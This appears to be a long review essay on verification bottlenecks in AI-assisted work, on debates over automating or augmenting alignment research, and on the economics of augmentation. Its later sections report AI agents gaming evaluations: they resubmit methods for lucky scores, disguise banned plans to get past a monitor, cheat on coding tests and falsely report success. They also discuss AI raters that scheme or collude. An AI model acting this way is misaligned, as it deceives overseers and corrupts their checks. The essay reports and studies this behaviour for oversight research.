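Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the main limit on what an economy can get from AI. Their model gives every task two costs:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience

Doubling computing power halves the time AI needs to generate an output but does not change the time a person needs to check it. The wait until the outcome is known can range from milliseconds for some programming errors to years for an investment in a new company. Experienced reviewers can judge sooner, but they also charge more, so hiring them does not always make checking cheaper.

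A firm automates a task when the AI costs less than a worker, and it checks the result when checking costs less than some budget. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that meet both conditions the "Safe Industrial Zone". Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check make up the "Runaway Risk Zone", where a firm may profit from using unchecked output.

Suppose a firm can spend $120 on a check that would catch a particular error. The error has a 5% chance of being present and would do $5,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $250 and society benefits from the check. But if the firm would pay for only $1,000 of the harm and its customers would bear the rest, the firm's own expected loss is $50. It saves $70 by skipping the check, and a competitor that does the check has higher costs. Catalini and colleagues therefore want liability rules that make firms pay for more of the harm.

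The "measurability gap" tracks the danger of unchecked automation by subtracting the share of tasks that people can afford to verify from the share that are cheap to automate. This can understate the problem because the two shares may cover different tasks. If 60% of tasks are cheap to automate and 60% are affordable to verify, the gap is zero. But if only 30% of tasks are both, half of the tasks that a firm could cheaply automate would go unchecked.

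The model's main weakness is that it assumes much of its conclusion. Computing power appears in the first formula but not the second, so the first cost is bound to fall faster. In practice, computing can also make checking cheaper, as when a program tests a travel plan or an assistant finds the right quotation for a fact-checker. Catalini and colleagues allow for tools that help experts see what an AI has done, but warn that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence" because the two share blind spots. Song's experiment supports a milder version of this warning, since the two models' blind spots only partly overlapped.

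### Whether human effort must grow with the task

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, asks how much human effort a task takes as it gets longer. Divide the task into E decisions. The AI can guess what the person wants for most of them, but for a share ν, the novel ones, the person has to say. The person also checks the output, corrects errors and breaks the task into pieces. Liang assumes that each of these activities takes a constant amount of effort per decision (c_v, c_c and c_d), so total human effort is

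H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

A better AI reduces the number in brackets, but a task that is twice as long still takes twice the effort. The same is true of tasks that are easier to verify. In one of Liang's calculations, v runs from 0 (only a person can check the output) to 1 (a program can check all of it), and

H/E = ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

If 30% of decisions are novel, effort per decision falls by almost 80%, from 0.37 to 0.08, as v goes from 0 to 1, because the AI can correct many of its own mistakes. Some effort is still needed because a test can show that an answer is wrong without showing what the person wanted.

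Liang concedes that the proportionality is "essentially bookkeeping", since the sum of four terms proportional to E must also be proportional to E. The model's value therefore depends on its assumptions, two of which are doubtful.

Bańka and Chudziak's formula supports the claim that checking grows with the length of the output when the reviewer wants to be confident that a document contains no errors at all. The claim does not hold when the reviewer only has to decide whether to reject a document in which a fifth of the claims are wrong, because five checks will find an error at least two-thirds of the time, however long the document is. Repairing a longer document does take more checking, because someone has to find every error.

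The other doubtful assumption is that the share of novel decisions stays constant. Someone who has explained how one form should look may not need to explain the next 50. If the AI learned so quickly that the chance of needing instructions fell in inverse proportion to the number of decisions already made, doubling a task of 1,000 decisions would add less than one decision for the person to specify. Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail because of learning during a task, but argues that no current system learns like this.

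Even if inspection effort does grow in proportion to a task's length, the effort per step depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. Suppose a person inspects often enough that the work between inspections has at least an 80% chance of being error-free. If the AI gets each step right 95% of the time, the person must inspect every four steps. At 99% it is every 22 steps, and at 99.9% every 223. A 1,000-step task would then need about 250, 45 or four inspections. If errors per step fall tenfold while people give the AI three times as much work, the total amount of inspection falls. Liang's model does not predict whether error rates will fall faster than workloads grow, so data are needed to tell whether reviewers are falling behind.

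### Twice the output at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The company reached the target in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

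The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
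| Merged | 91% | 85% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests that received a human comment rose by about two-thirds, so people were doing more careful review in total. But the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

There was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and do not show whether the code will be hard to maintain. The results also fit several explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the old reviews may never have caught very much.

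Code review became less thorough overall, but reviewers did not approve AI-authored code more readily than other code. AI-authored pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging than similar-sized changes by the same developer in the same month.

A larger sample shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did show signs of it. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. Some of the other changes may have contained undetected AI-written code. Reviewers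 with more to read also probably have less time for every change, including those written without AI.

Other studies seem to disagree. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of five AI agents attract more comments than those from people. But a long change can receive more comments in total and still fewer per line. Review practice also varies between projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with no ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

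### More code than finished software

If people are the bottleneck, finished products should increase much less than code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved changes to code) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

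Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows it, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. At that elasticity, in a single stage where both inputs start out equally important, doubling the code would raise output by about 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%.

Besides reviewing, people in this chain decide what to build and when to release it, and the study does not isolate the effect of each step. A release also may not be useful. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have had time to find them.

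### How approval becomes a formality

A silent approval can follow a careful reading, and half of the pull requests at the company with the target already received one before output doubled. But a lack of time makes careful reading less likely. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for genuine review as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items, L the time each one needs and C the time reviewers have. A reviewer with 30 hours a week can spend half an hour on each of 60 items. If 120 arrive, either half of them go unread or each gets 15 minutes.

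Naito cites research on patent examiners, who are allowed less time per application after a promotion. Once promoted, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Haste seems to lead to mistaken approvals more than mistaken rejections. Approving takes a click, while objecting requires a reason, usually a reply to the author, and later a second look, so a reviewer who is unsure and short of time will find it easier to approve.

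Incentives and habit also limit human review. The company's target counted merged pull requests, not careful reviews, so a reviewer who raised objections slowed everyone's progress toward it. Someone who has just read 50 sound items will also expect the next one to be sound. Naito notes that people are especially likely to miss errors when errors are rare.

An organisation may not notice that its reviewers are catching a smaller share of faulty items, because it mostly learns about the ones they catch. Suppose 5% of 1,000 items are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of those. They catch 40 and miss 10. If the volume triples and they catch only 30%, they catch 45 and miss 105. The number of known faulty items has barely changed, but the number missed is more than ten times as high.

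Academic publishing may already have reached the limits of human review capacity. Naito cites estimates that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a major AI conference, and that about one in 20 papers accepted at two other conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. Reviewers approved those papers, although looking up a reference's title takes seconds.

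### Rationing attention

Hiring more reviewers only delays the overload if volume keeps growing by a constant percentage. In Naito's model, if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years. At the company with the target, where volume tripled in little more than a year, doubling capacity would postpone it by less than a year. Slowing the growth is more effective. With fixed capacity, halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. These calculations assume that growth continues, which is uncertain, but they explain why most proposals try to use reviewers' attention better or limit the demand for it.

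**Risk-based sampling** directs reviewers to the items most likely to be wrong or cause harm. In the example of the 40 claims, suppose the AI flags 10 as uncertain and the wrong claim is among them 60% of the time. Checking eight of the flagged claims finds the error 48% of the time, compared with 20% for eight chosen at random, and confidence after a pass is 66% rather than 56%.

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) estimates how much less output people would need to review if models cited sources and stated their confidence. Ahuja, an independent researcher, ran four models on six document tasks typical of regulated financial firms, such as extracting the terms of a fund. This was a benchmark rather than a study of firms at work, and four of the six tasks used made-up documents. The goal was to leave errors in no more than 1% of the output. When the models gave no confidence, Ahuja counted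 all of their output as needing review. When they had to cite sources and state their confidence, a reviewer would have needed to check only 49%.

The saving is smaller than it looks, because the plain models were wrong only about 3.8% of the time. A perfect checker who read a random 74% of their output would also have left errors in about 1% on average. Even with confidence scores, three of the 20 combinations of model and task exceeded the 1% limit on new documents. In summaries of real filings, the scores barely distinguished right from wrong (an AUROC of 0.52). Having the models recheck their own work reduced the review to 44% of output, but four combinations then exceeded the limit. Ahuja did not test citations and confidence separately, so the benefit of each is unknown.

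Submission caps limit what reviewers receive. According to Naito, the preprint site arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month in 2026. Naito proposes capping total reading load instead of the number of submissions, since a patent application with 50 claims and 120 pages takes far longer to examine than one with three claims and ten pages. Anything beyond the cap would wait. In simulations, this postponed overload by a median of three years compared with expanding review alone, but Naito assumed the inputs instead of measuring them. The advantage usually disappeared if the cap's effect faded within about six years. A cap can be applied without reading the submissions first, so it delays good work along with bad.

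**Clearer artefacts** reduce the time needed to review each item. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, observes that the argument in a scientific paper is spread over many pages of prose, and every reviewer has to reconstruct it. Ma proposes that authors also supply a "blueprint", a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that work done once by the author benefits every later reader. In the fact-checking experiments, raters did better when they could see the relevant quotations, which gives some reason for optimism. But Ma has built only a prototype and has not measured whether it saves time. An AI could also produce a tidy blueprint for a bad paper, and reviewers might trust it as readily as people trust a fluent explanation.

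The software company relied mostly on AI pre-screening. If the screen only adds warnings, people have more to read, and many of the warnings may be false, as in Song's experiment. Allowing the screen to return work to its author saves reviewers' time but risks rejecting good work. Letting it approve work alone, as the company began to do for some changes late in the study, saves the most time, but then no person sees the errors it misses.

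Random checks can at least measure how common those errors are. Eight claims are too few to certify one document, but a modest sample can be enough to estimate the error rate across a large volume of work. If reviewers carefully examine 300 randomly chosen changes that were approved automatically and find no faults, the true fault rate is unlikely to be above 1%. The same sample size works whether the company approves 3,000 changes a month or 300,000.

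## Augmentation as a strategy for alignment research

Alignment researchers have less room for error than programmers, who can usually fix a bug later if an AI tool approves faulty code. An AI system that judges whether its successor is safe may share the successor's faults, and nobody may find out until the successor is in use. Some researchers therefore want people to keep directing the work, even if that makes it slower. Others expect to hand most of it over to AI. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, supports using AI labour on the problem as much as possible but wants to distinguish the ways automating the research could fail.

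### Cyborgism

*Cyborgism* (Kees Dupuis and janus, 2023) proposes that researchers use language models heavily but do all the steering themselves. It responds to an OpenAI plan under which AI assistants would do more and more alignment research while people mostly oversaw them.

Kees Dupuis and janus propose using base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. A base model will plausibly continue any document, whoever is speaking in it, and has no stable goal. It also becomes incoherent over long texts, has no information about its present situation beyond the prompt, and produces erratic results. A company that wants an autonomous research assistant has to fix all these weaknesses. Kees Dupuis and janus argue that the fixes are the "missing pieces" of a powerful autonomous agent, which could eventually take control of the future away from people.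 They would leave the model as it is and have a person supply the goals, the long-range planning and the contact with reality.

Some of the model's weaknesses become useful when a researcher checks its output. Someone who reads several answers and keeps one cares about the best answer, so erratic output is an advantage, whereas the maker of a public chatbot worries about the worst. The model's lack of memory also helps, because after three hours of work it can still approach the problem afresh, which the researcher may no longer be able to do.

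Their main example of a suitable tool is Loom, an interface that arranges text as a branching tree. Suppose a researcher is exploring why an AI system might behave well only during tests. The researcher writes an opening paragraph and asks for five continuations. One turns into a science fiction story, two repeat the opening in other words, and one gets a basic fact about training wrong. The fifth compares the system to a factory whose managers know when the inspector is coming. The researcher prunes the first four, edits a sentence in the fifth, and asks for five continuations of that. If that branch isn't useful, the researcher can go back to any earlier point and start another branch.

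Pruning as the text grows takes much less reading than choosing among finished drafts. Suppose a useful note needs ten sound passages in a row, and each passage the model writes has a 50% chance of being sound. A draft written in one go will be sound throughout about 0.1% of the time. If the person sees four versions of each passage and always recognises a sound one, the chance of completing all ten is

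(1 − 0.5⁴)¹⁰ = 52%

With this method, the person reads at most 40 passages. They would need about 760 complete drafts to have the same chance of getting one sound note. But the method depends on the person's judgement at every step. If one in ten of the passages they keep is unsound, only 35% of the finished notes will be sound throughout. The real figure could be lower, because a base model that has made one mistake tends to make more.

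Kees Dupuis and janus admit that most of the evidence for their approach is anecdotal. janus built Loom after months of experimenting with GPT-3, but found the model too weak to help much with alignment research directly. The benefits were mainly indirect, such as a better sense of how language models behave.

Part of their case is also weaker now. They warned that turning language models into autonomous researchers would bring dangerous AI closer, but companies have since built such agents, so a research group that declines to build them now prevents much less. Their other argument still applies. An agent that does part of the thinking may have preferences that nobody can see, and these can influence the result at many small steps. In a "cyborg", as they define it, only the human's preferences coordinate the work.

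### Making models more useful for safety

Abram Demski (2024) begins *LLMs for Alignment Research* by complaining that, although he could get a model to fix bad code by repeatedly pointing out the problems, he got "garbage" when he discussed technical alignment research with it. The models agreed with whatever he said and summarised his points back to him, and their attempts at structured reasoning were usually wrong.

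This is one expert's impression, mostly of versions of Claude that are now several generations old. Demski's alignment research is mathematical and philosophical, and a commenter pointed out that many safety researchers spend much of their time on ordinary programming and mathematics, where models were already useful. Demski also notes that beginners gain more from these models than experts do, so he may be a better alignment researcher than programmer.

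If his impression was right, though, each new model sped up capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more powerful) more than safety research. Demski wants developers to aim for the opposite, including in the models they sell to the public. A rough calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose that at today's pace, researchers need 20 years to solve alignment and 15 to build dangerous AI. A tool that doubles the speed of both kinds of research reduces these to 10 and 7.5 years, and the dangerous AI still arrives first. A tool that doubles the speed of alignment research but makes capabilities research only 20% faster gives 10 and 12.5 years. If the times needed are A and C, and the tool multiplies the two speeds by a and c, alignment comes first only when

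a / c > A / C

In this example, the tool has to help alignment research at least a third more than it helps capabilities research.

Demski also thinks developers and customers are biased towards autonomous systems. His brother once told Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he was thinking about making a role-playing game, and it immediately produced a list of generic advice. He already had a specific idea, so asking what kind of game he meant would have been more useful. Demski suggests several reasons for this bias. A developer can use a collection of finished pictures to train a model to produce whole pictures, while training it to help an artist may require data about how artists work. A button that does the whole job is also easier to imagine, and more attractive to whoever controls the budget.

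He proposes pairing engineers, who would build research tools, with safety researchers, who would test them. The researchers should have an approach to alignment other than "use AI to speed up alignment research", since otherwise there is no independent idea for the AI to speed up. He also wants better ways to correct a model than a thumbs-down button. In one design, the researcher highlights a faulty passage and chooses or writes a correction. The system then proposes a general rule that would prevent the fault and shows how it would change other answers, so the researcher can revise the rule before it takes effect.

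### Objections to cyborgism

Tools that help alignment researchers think will probably help capabilities researchers too. Kees Dupuis and janus call this the weakest link in their plan. They reply that alignment research is more verbal and philosophical than capabilities research, so some tools might help it more. They also suggest avoiding public demonstrations, restricting access, and abandoning a project if it becomes too risky. But they expect these barriers to work less well as the tools become more successful, because more people will want to use the tools.

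Useful tools may also gradually become agents. Kees Dupuis and janus compare this to improving a missile. Better fins and sights make it more accurate only up to a point, because nobody can predict the wind perfectly, so the next improvement is to let it steer itself. Similarly, a record of which branches a skilled researcher kept would be good data for training a model to do the pruning. The only defence they offer is to choose directions where the trade-off is obvious and to remain vigilant, which is hard to rely on in a competitive industry.

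Others object that the person will be the slow step. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes the problem. If a model takes over a share d of the work and does it k times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − d) + d/k)

If the model does half the work, research can go at most twice as fast, however fast the model is, and if it does 90%, at most ten times as fast. Autonomous agents don't have this limit. One critic doubted that cyborgism would speed up research by even 50%.

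Supporters reply that nobody knows how far human-steered systems can go, and that better tools would raise the limit. Kees Dupuis and janus also hope for new kinds of thinking, which Amdahl's law doesn't cover because it assumes the work stays the same. They aim to get as much useful work as possible out of language models before agents take over, and don't claim that cyborgs will outperform agents indefinitely. This concedes much of the objection. A better reply is that speed is only valuable if the results are right. If the remaining 10% of the work is deciding whether a result can be trusted, an organisation that removes it will produce papers faster but may not make faster progress.

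Prolonged use might also change the user. People who have worked with base models for long periods describe losing the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text, losing sleep, and getting caught in chains of negative thinking. Defenders reply that a model trained only to predict text has not been trained to influence its reader, and that seeing a dozen continuations side by side makes each seem less authoritative. This reply is weaker for some of cyborgism's longer-term plans, such as personalised models trained on a researcher's own interactions. There is little evidence beyond personal accounts, but the fact-checking experiments showed that a displayed verdict can sway people within an hour or two. A researcher who spends months choosing among a model's suggestions may still make every choice, but from a range of ideas that the model has narrowed.

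### Why keep people in oversight

Judging AI outputs is a smaller job than directing research. The DeepMind fact-checking study gives three reasons for keeping people involved in judging them: people and AI have complementary abilities, human values are the standard AI systems should meet, and AI raters may not be trustworthy.

The argument from complementary abilities is the easiest to test. It held in Jain and colleagues' study, but barely on the nine datasets that Xu and colleagues tested. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" because the right way to combine people and AI changes as raters improve. It will also change as models improve. If accuracy is the only reason for involving people, they should no longer be involved once they stop improving it.

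Some researchers expect this to be a long way off. In *Human AI complementarity for alignment*, Sampura Research announced a nonprofit whose founders left DeepMind to work on combining people and AI as judges, with an initial $11 million grant. They expect people to have strengths that complement AI for many years. They also say that most researchers in the field use language models in place of human judges, partly because it is cheaper and faster. If so, evidence for human contributions may be scarce partly because few studies look for it. The announcement drew the same objection as cyborgism, that a method that makes judges better at spotting bad answers can also help developers train more capable models.

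The argument from values doesn't depend on people being accurate. Something is a human value only if people hold it, so information about the standard has to come from people. Critics reply that people are inconsistent and that their answers change with the wording of a question or with recent reading. They would rather have an AI learn an account of human values that allows for this inconsistency. If the AI could predict what a committee of people would decide, the committee would not need to meet. The DeepMind researchers ask how anyone would know that the prediction was right, and they point out that values change.

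That is a good reason to keep asking people, but not to have them rate every output. A developer could compare the AI's predictions with the decisions of real committees on a random sample of cases and leave the rest to the AI. The sample would be least informative about situations unlike any that people have faced, where the predictions are also most likely to fail. And the argument covers only questions of value, since what people want doesn't affect whether, for example, a sentence about phosphorus in lakes is true.

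The reason for augmentation most specific to alignment is that developers may not be able to trust an AI rater. It might deceive them, collude with the system it is rating, or behave well in training and differently afterwards. Human raters can protect against this even if they are less accurate on average, as long as they can recognise the failure when they see it. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, people noticed some deception that the AI missed, but splitting conversations into subtasks hid it from them.

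In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues agree that human judgement matters at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing finished systems, but they attribute much of the difficulty to people themselves. They list five bottlenecks: judgement is biased and depends on context, values differ and conflict, attention is limited, people are poor at reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and they can verify only what they have the expertise to understand. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, conclude that cognitive and social scientists should study how to strengthen human supervision. Someone who favours automation could cite the same bottlenecks as reasons to rely on people less.

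### Automated researchers and 28 people

The most direct comparison so far comes from Anthropic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, the process was as follows:

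1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five others each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by using test data or copying a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored it.
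5. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

A method that raised a score from 40% to 70% would therefore get 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean over three to five tests, so a method that failed to improve even one of them would get zero overall. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

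In all ten cases, the leading method beat the untrained model on a further test the agents never saw. The methods selected for wider testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They mostly held up in Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour for each agent, five agents would have cost about $130 for that time, not counting the computing for training and testing. One person working for eight hours cost $1,200.

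Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the people could not run their ideas and revise them. That was a serious handicap under the scoring, because an idea that worked well on three tests but slightly worsened the fourth scored zero, and its author could not find out why. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

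The agents also tried many more methods than the researchers did. For each failure, the agents' best result came from about 150 methods, and the best human result from about four. If every method, human or AI, had been equally likely to be the best, the agents would have won a given comparison about 97% of the time and all seven about 82% of the time. The agents could therefore win all seven without a typical agent's idea being better than a typical researcher's. Their wins show what a large automated search can achieve when a program can score the results, which is the generate-and-filter arrangement with a program as the filter. Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

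Another result is harder to reconcile with the case for augmentation. In 30 new runs, the researchers told the agents to implement a human idea and then improve on it. These runs did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents different human ideas did not help either.

But the agents without a human idea still depended on human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a single published approach, and removing the literature survey reduced the score from 29.4% to 20.7%, though that was only one run. The experiment tested whether eight hours of an expert's time added anything to years of published work, so it did not cover a researcher who steers throughout, as cyborgism proposes.

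In an early follow-up, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 a version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found about 2,400 training examples that brought the model's alignment score on Petri to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This test is closer than the main experiment to the situation that matters, in which a weaker system helps to align a stronger one. But it is weaker evidence, because Sonnet 5 was working to improve the same Petri score that the researchers report.

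A second check of all 1,601 attempts confirmed that agents cheated in 39 (2.4%), and none of these became a reported method. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, an agent tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer by disguising it. The true rate could be higher, since Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the judge of what counted as cheating, and may have had the same blind spots in both roles. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one might manipulate the evaluation itself.

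### Errors that nobody notices

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because tests for them already existed. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) focus on the work that has no such test. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, as does much of the team behind *AI alignment is a human problem*.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. At each step, somebody has to estimate the probability that the new system is not "scheming", meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The researchers argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if every agent were honest. Developers can't safely test what a powerful system would do if it had the opportunity to cause serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models,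 and judge how much it proves. Human judgement on such questions is often systematically wrong, so an agent trained on human approval will learn the same errors.

Combining results can also make a developer overconfident, even if each experiment is correct, when the experiments are not independent. Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and then runs five experiments, each with a result that is three times as likely if the model is safe. If the experiments are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise from 1:1 to 3⁵:1, or 243:1, and the developer can be 99.6% confident. If all five repeat the same information because they share an assumption about how the model behaves under test, the odds are only 3:1, and the developer should be 75% confident.

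Human researchers make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until experiment and a better theory forced them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find, for several reasons. Training on human approval will tend to leave the errors that reviewers miss. Some errors will be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Copies of one model will also repeat the same mistakes across a great deal of work, and some arguments may become too difficult for people to follow.

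In physics, later experiments usually expose errors. King argues that science suits AI partly because nature does not try to deceive the scientist. Alignment researchers can't count on either advantage. The system they study may behave differently when someone is watching, and they might discover a mistake only after a dangerous model has been released.

This argument is mostly about future systems, and Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often reviewers miss such errors. They do cite problems in current models, but acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

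Their argument weakens the case for full automation but also applies to cyborgism. Someone who prunes a tree of continuations keeps the passages that seem right to them, so they select persuasive errors as well as good ideas. Keeping the human in control does not solve this if the human's judgement is the problem. Bowkis and colleagues look instead to two unfinished lines of research. One is to train agents on tasks that people can check, and learn to predict how well those agents will do on tasks that people can't. The other is scalable oversight, for example breaking a hard judgement into easier ones, though they doubt that existing methods can handle overlapping evidence.

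### What would settle the disagreement

The case for automation would be much stronger if agents succeeded at problems for which nobody had given them a test. Chen and colleagues suggest one way to check this: have a model predict rare or new failures in the next generation of AI systems using only what developers know about the current one. If its predictions were regularly correct, agents could take over part of the work that their experiment left to people. If agents kept improving on existing tests but nobody foresaw the new failures, people would still have to decide what to look for.

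Supporters of augmentation need an experiment that compares researchers who steer AI throughout a project with agents working alone, giving both the same budget and freedom to revise. If the researchers added nothing on open-ended problems either, the performance argument for cyborgism would fail. If the researchers did better, that would still not satisfy Demski unless the tools helped capabilities researchers less than alignment researchers.

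Neither result would show whether a safety assessment is calibrated, which is what Bowkis and colleagues need to know. Experimenters could test this by hiding faults in some models and not in others, asking people, agents and mixed teams how likely each model is to be safe, and comparing the estimates with the truth. Even then, somebody would have to judge whether the planted faults resemble natural ones, and Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement is unreliable on that kind of question.

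## The economic case for augmentation, and its critics

Alignment researchers who favour augmentation worry about mistakes that nobody notices. The economic argument for augmentation would apply even if AI never made a mistake, because a worker whose job a machine can do for less has little bargaining power, however much the machine adds to total output.

### The Turing Trap

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that building machines to imitate people weakens workers and creates less wealth than augmenting them would, but that researchers, companies and governments have too much incentive to build such machines.

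The claim about weakness draws on the theory of incomplete contracts, in which whoever controls an asset essential to production can demand a share of the proceeds. Practical knowledge has long been such an asset. A company can hire an experienced machinist, but it can't own what the machinist knows, so it has to keep paying the machinist. If it can put that knowledge into software, it can own the software and copy it. Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could still share its income widely. But people who no longer contributed to production would depend on whoever controlled the technology, and could do little if their share shrank. The trap is that they might have no way out of this dependence, because concentrated wealth also tends to bring political power.

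Brynjolfsson argues that augmentation creates more value than automation. He imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bloodletting. The Greeks would have had leisure and unlimited clay pots, but nothing like modern health or living standards. Most of the value created since then has come from goods that even ancient kings didn't have, and 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

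The thought experiment is a good argument for inventing new things, but it doesn't show that people have to be the ones who make them. A highly automated factory can produce a new medicine, and an AI that could do everything people do could presumably invent things too. Median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, which supports Brynjolfsson's case, but he warns that the technologies now in development may not follow the same pattern.

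Brynjolfsson's last claim is that incentives favour replacing workers over augmenting them. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the goal is achievable. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing process than to redesign the process, and labour is the largest cost in almost every company's budget. Tax policy also favours replacement, since the top US federal rate in 2021 was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains. If two companies each make a billion dollars in profit and only one has employees, that one also generates payroll taxes and income taxes.

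The tax difference is easy to verify. The motives attributed to researchers and managers are plausible, but Brynjolfsson supports them mainly with examples, which aren't enough to determine how much automation is too much. He proposes correcting the incentives without slowing technology down. In a footnote, he concedes that the line between complements and substitutes for labour "can be trickier in practice", so he prefers broad tax and training incentives to rules about particular technologies.

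### When each worker's output doubles

A tool that makes workers more productive can still cost some of them their jobs. Suppose it doubles each worker's output and competition halves the price. What happens to employment depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the elasticity is a constant ε, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^ε. Each worker now makes twice as much, so

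employment after / employment before = 2^ε / 2

| Elasticity of demand | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141% of the old level | 71% of the old level |
| 1 | 200% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 283% | 141% |

A tool that augments workers can reduce or increase their numbers, depending on how much demand grows. Most people need only one tax return a year, so a tool that doubled each tax preparer's output would probably reduce the number of preparers. Brynjolfsson points out that jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but demand for air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots.

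Pay is uncertain too. If workers make twice as many items an hour and each sells for half as much, the value of an hour's work hasn't changed, so there is no extra money for a raise. If the price falls by only a quarter, that value rises by 50%, but sales grow less, and even with an elasticity of 1.5, employment falls to 77% of its old level. The workers who remain may earn more, or the company may keep the difference.

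### Five kinds of technical change

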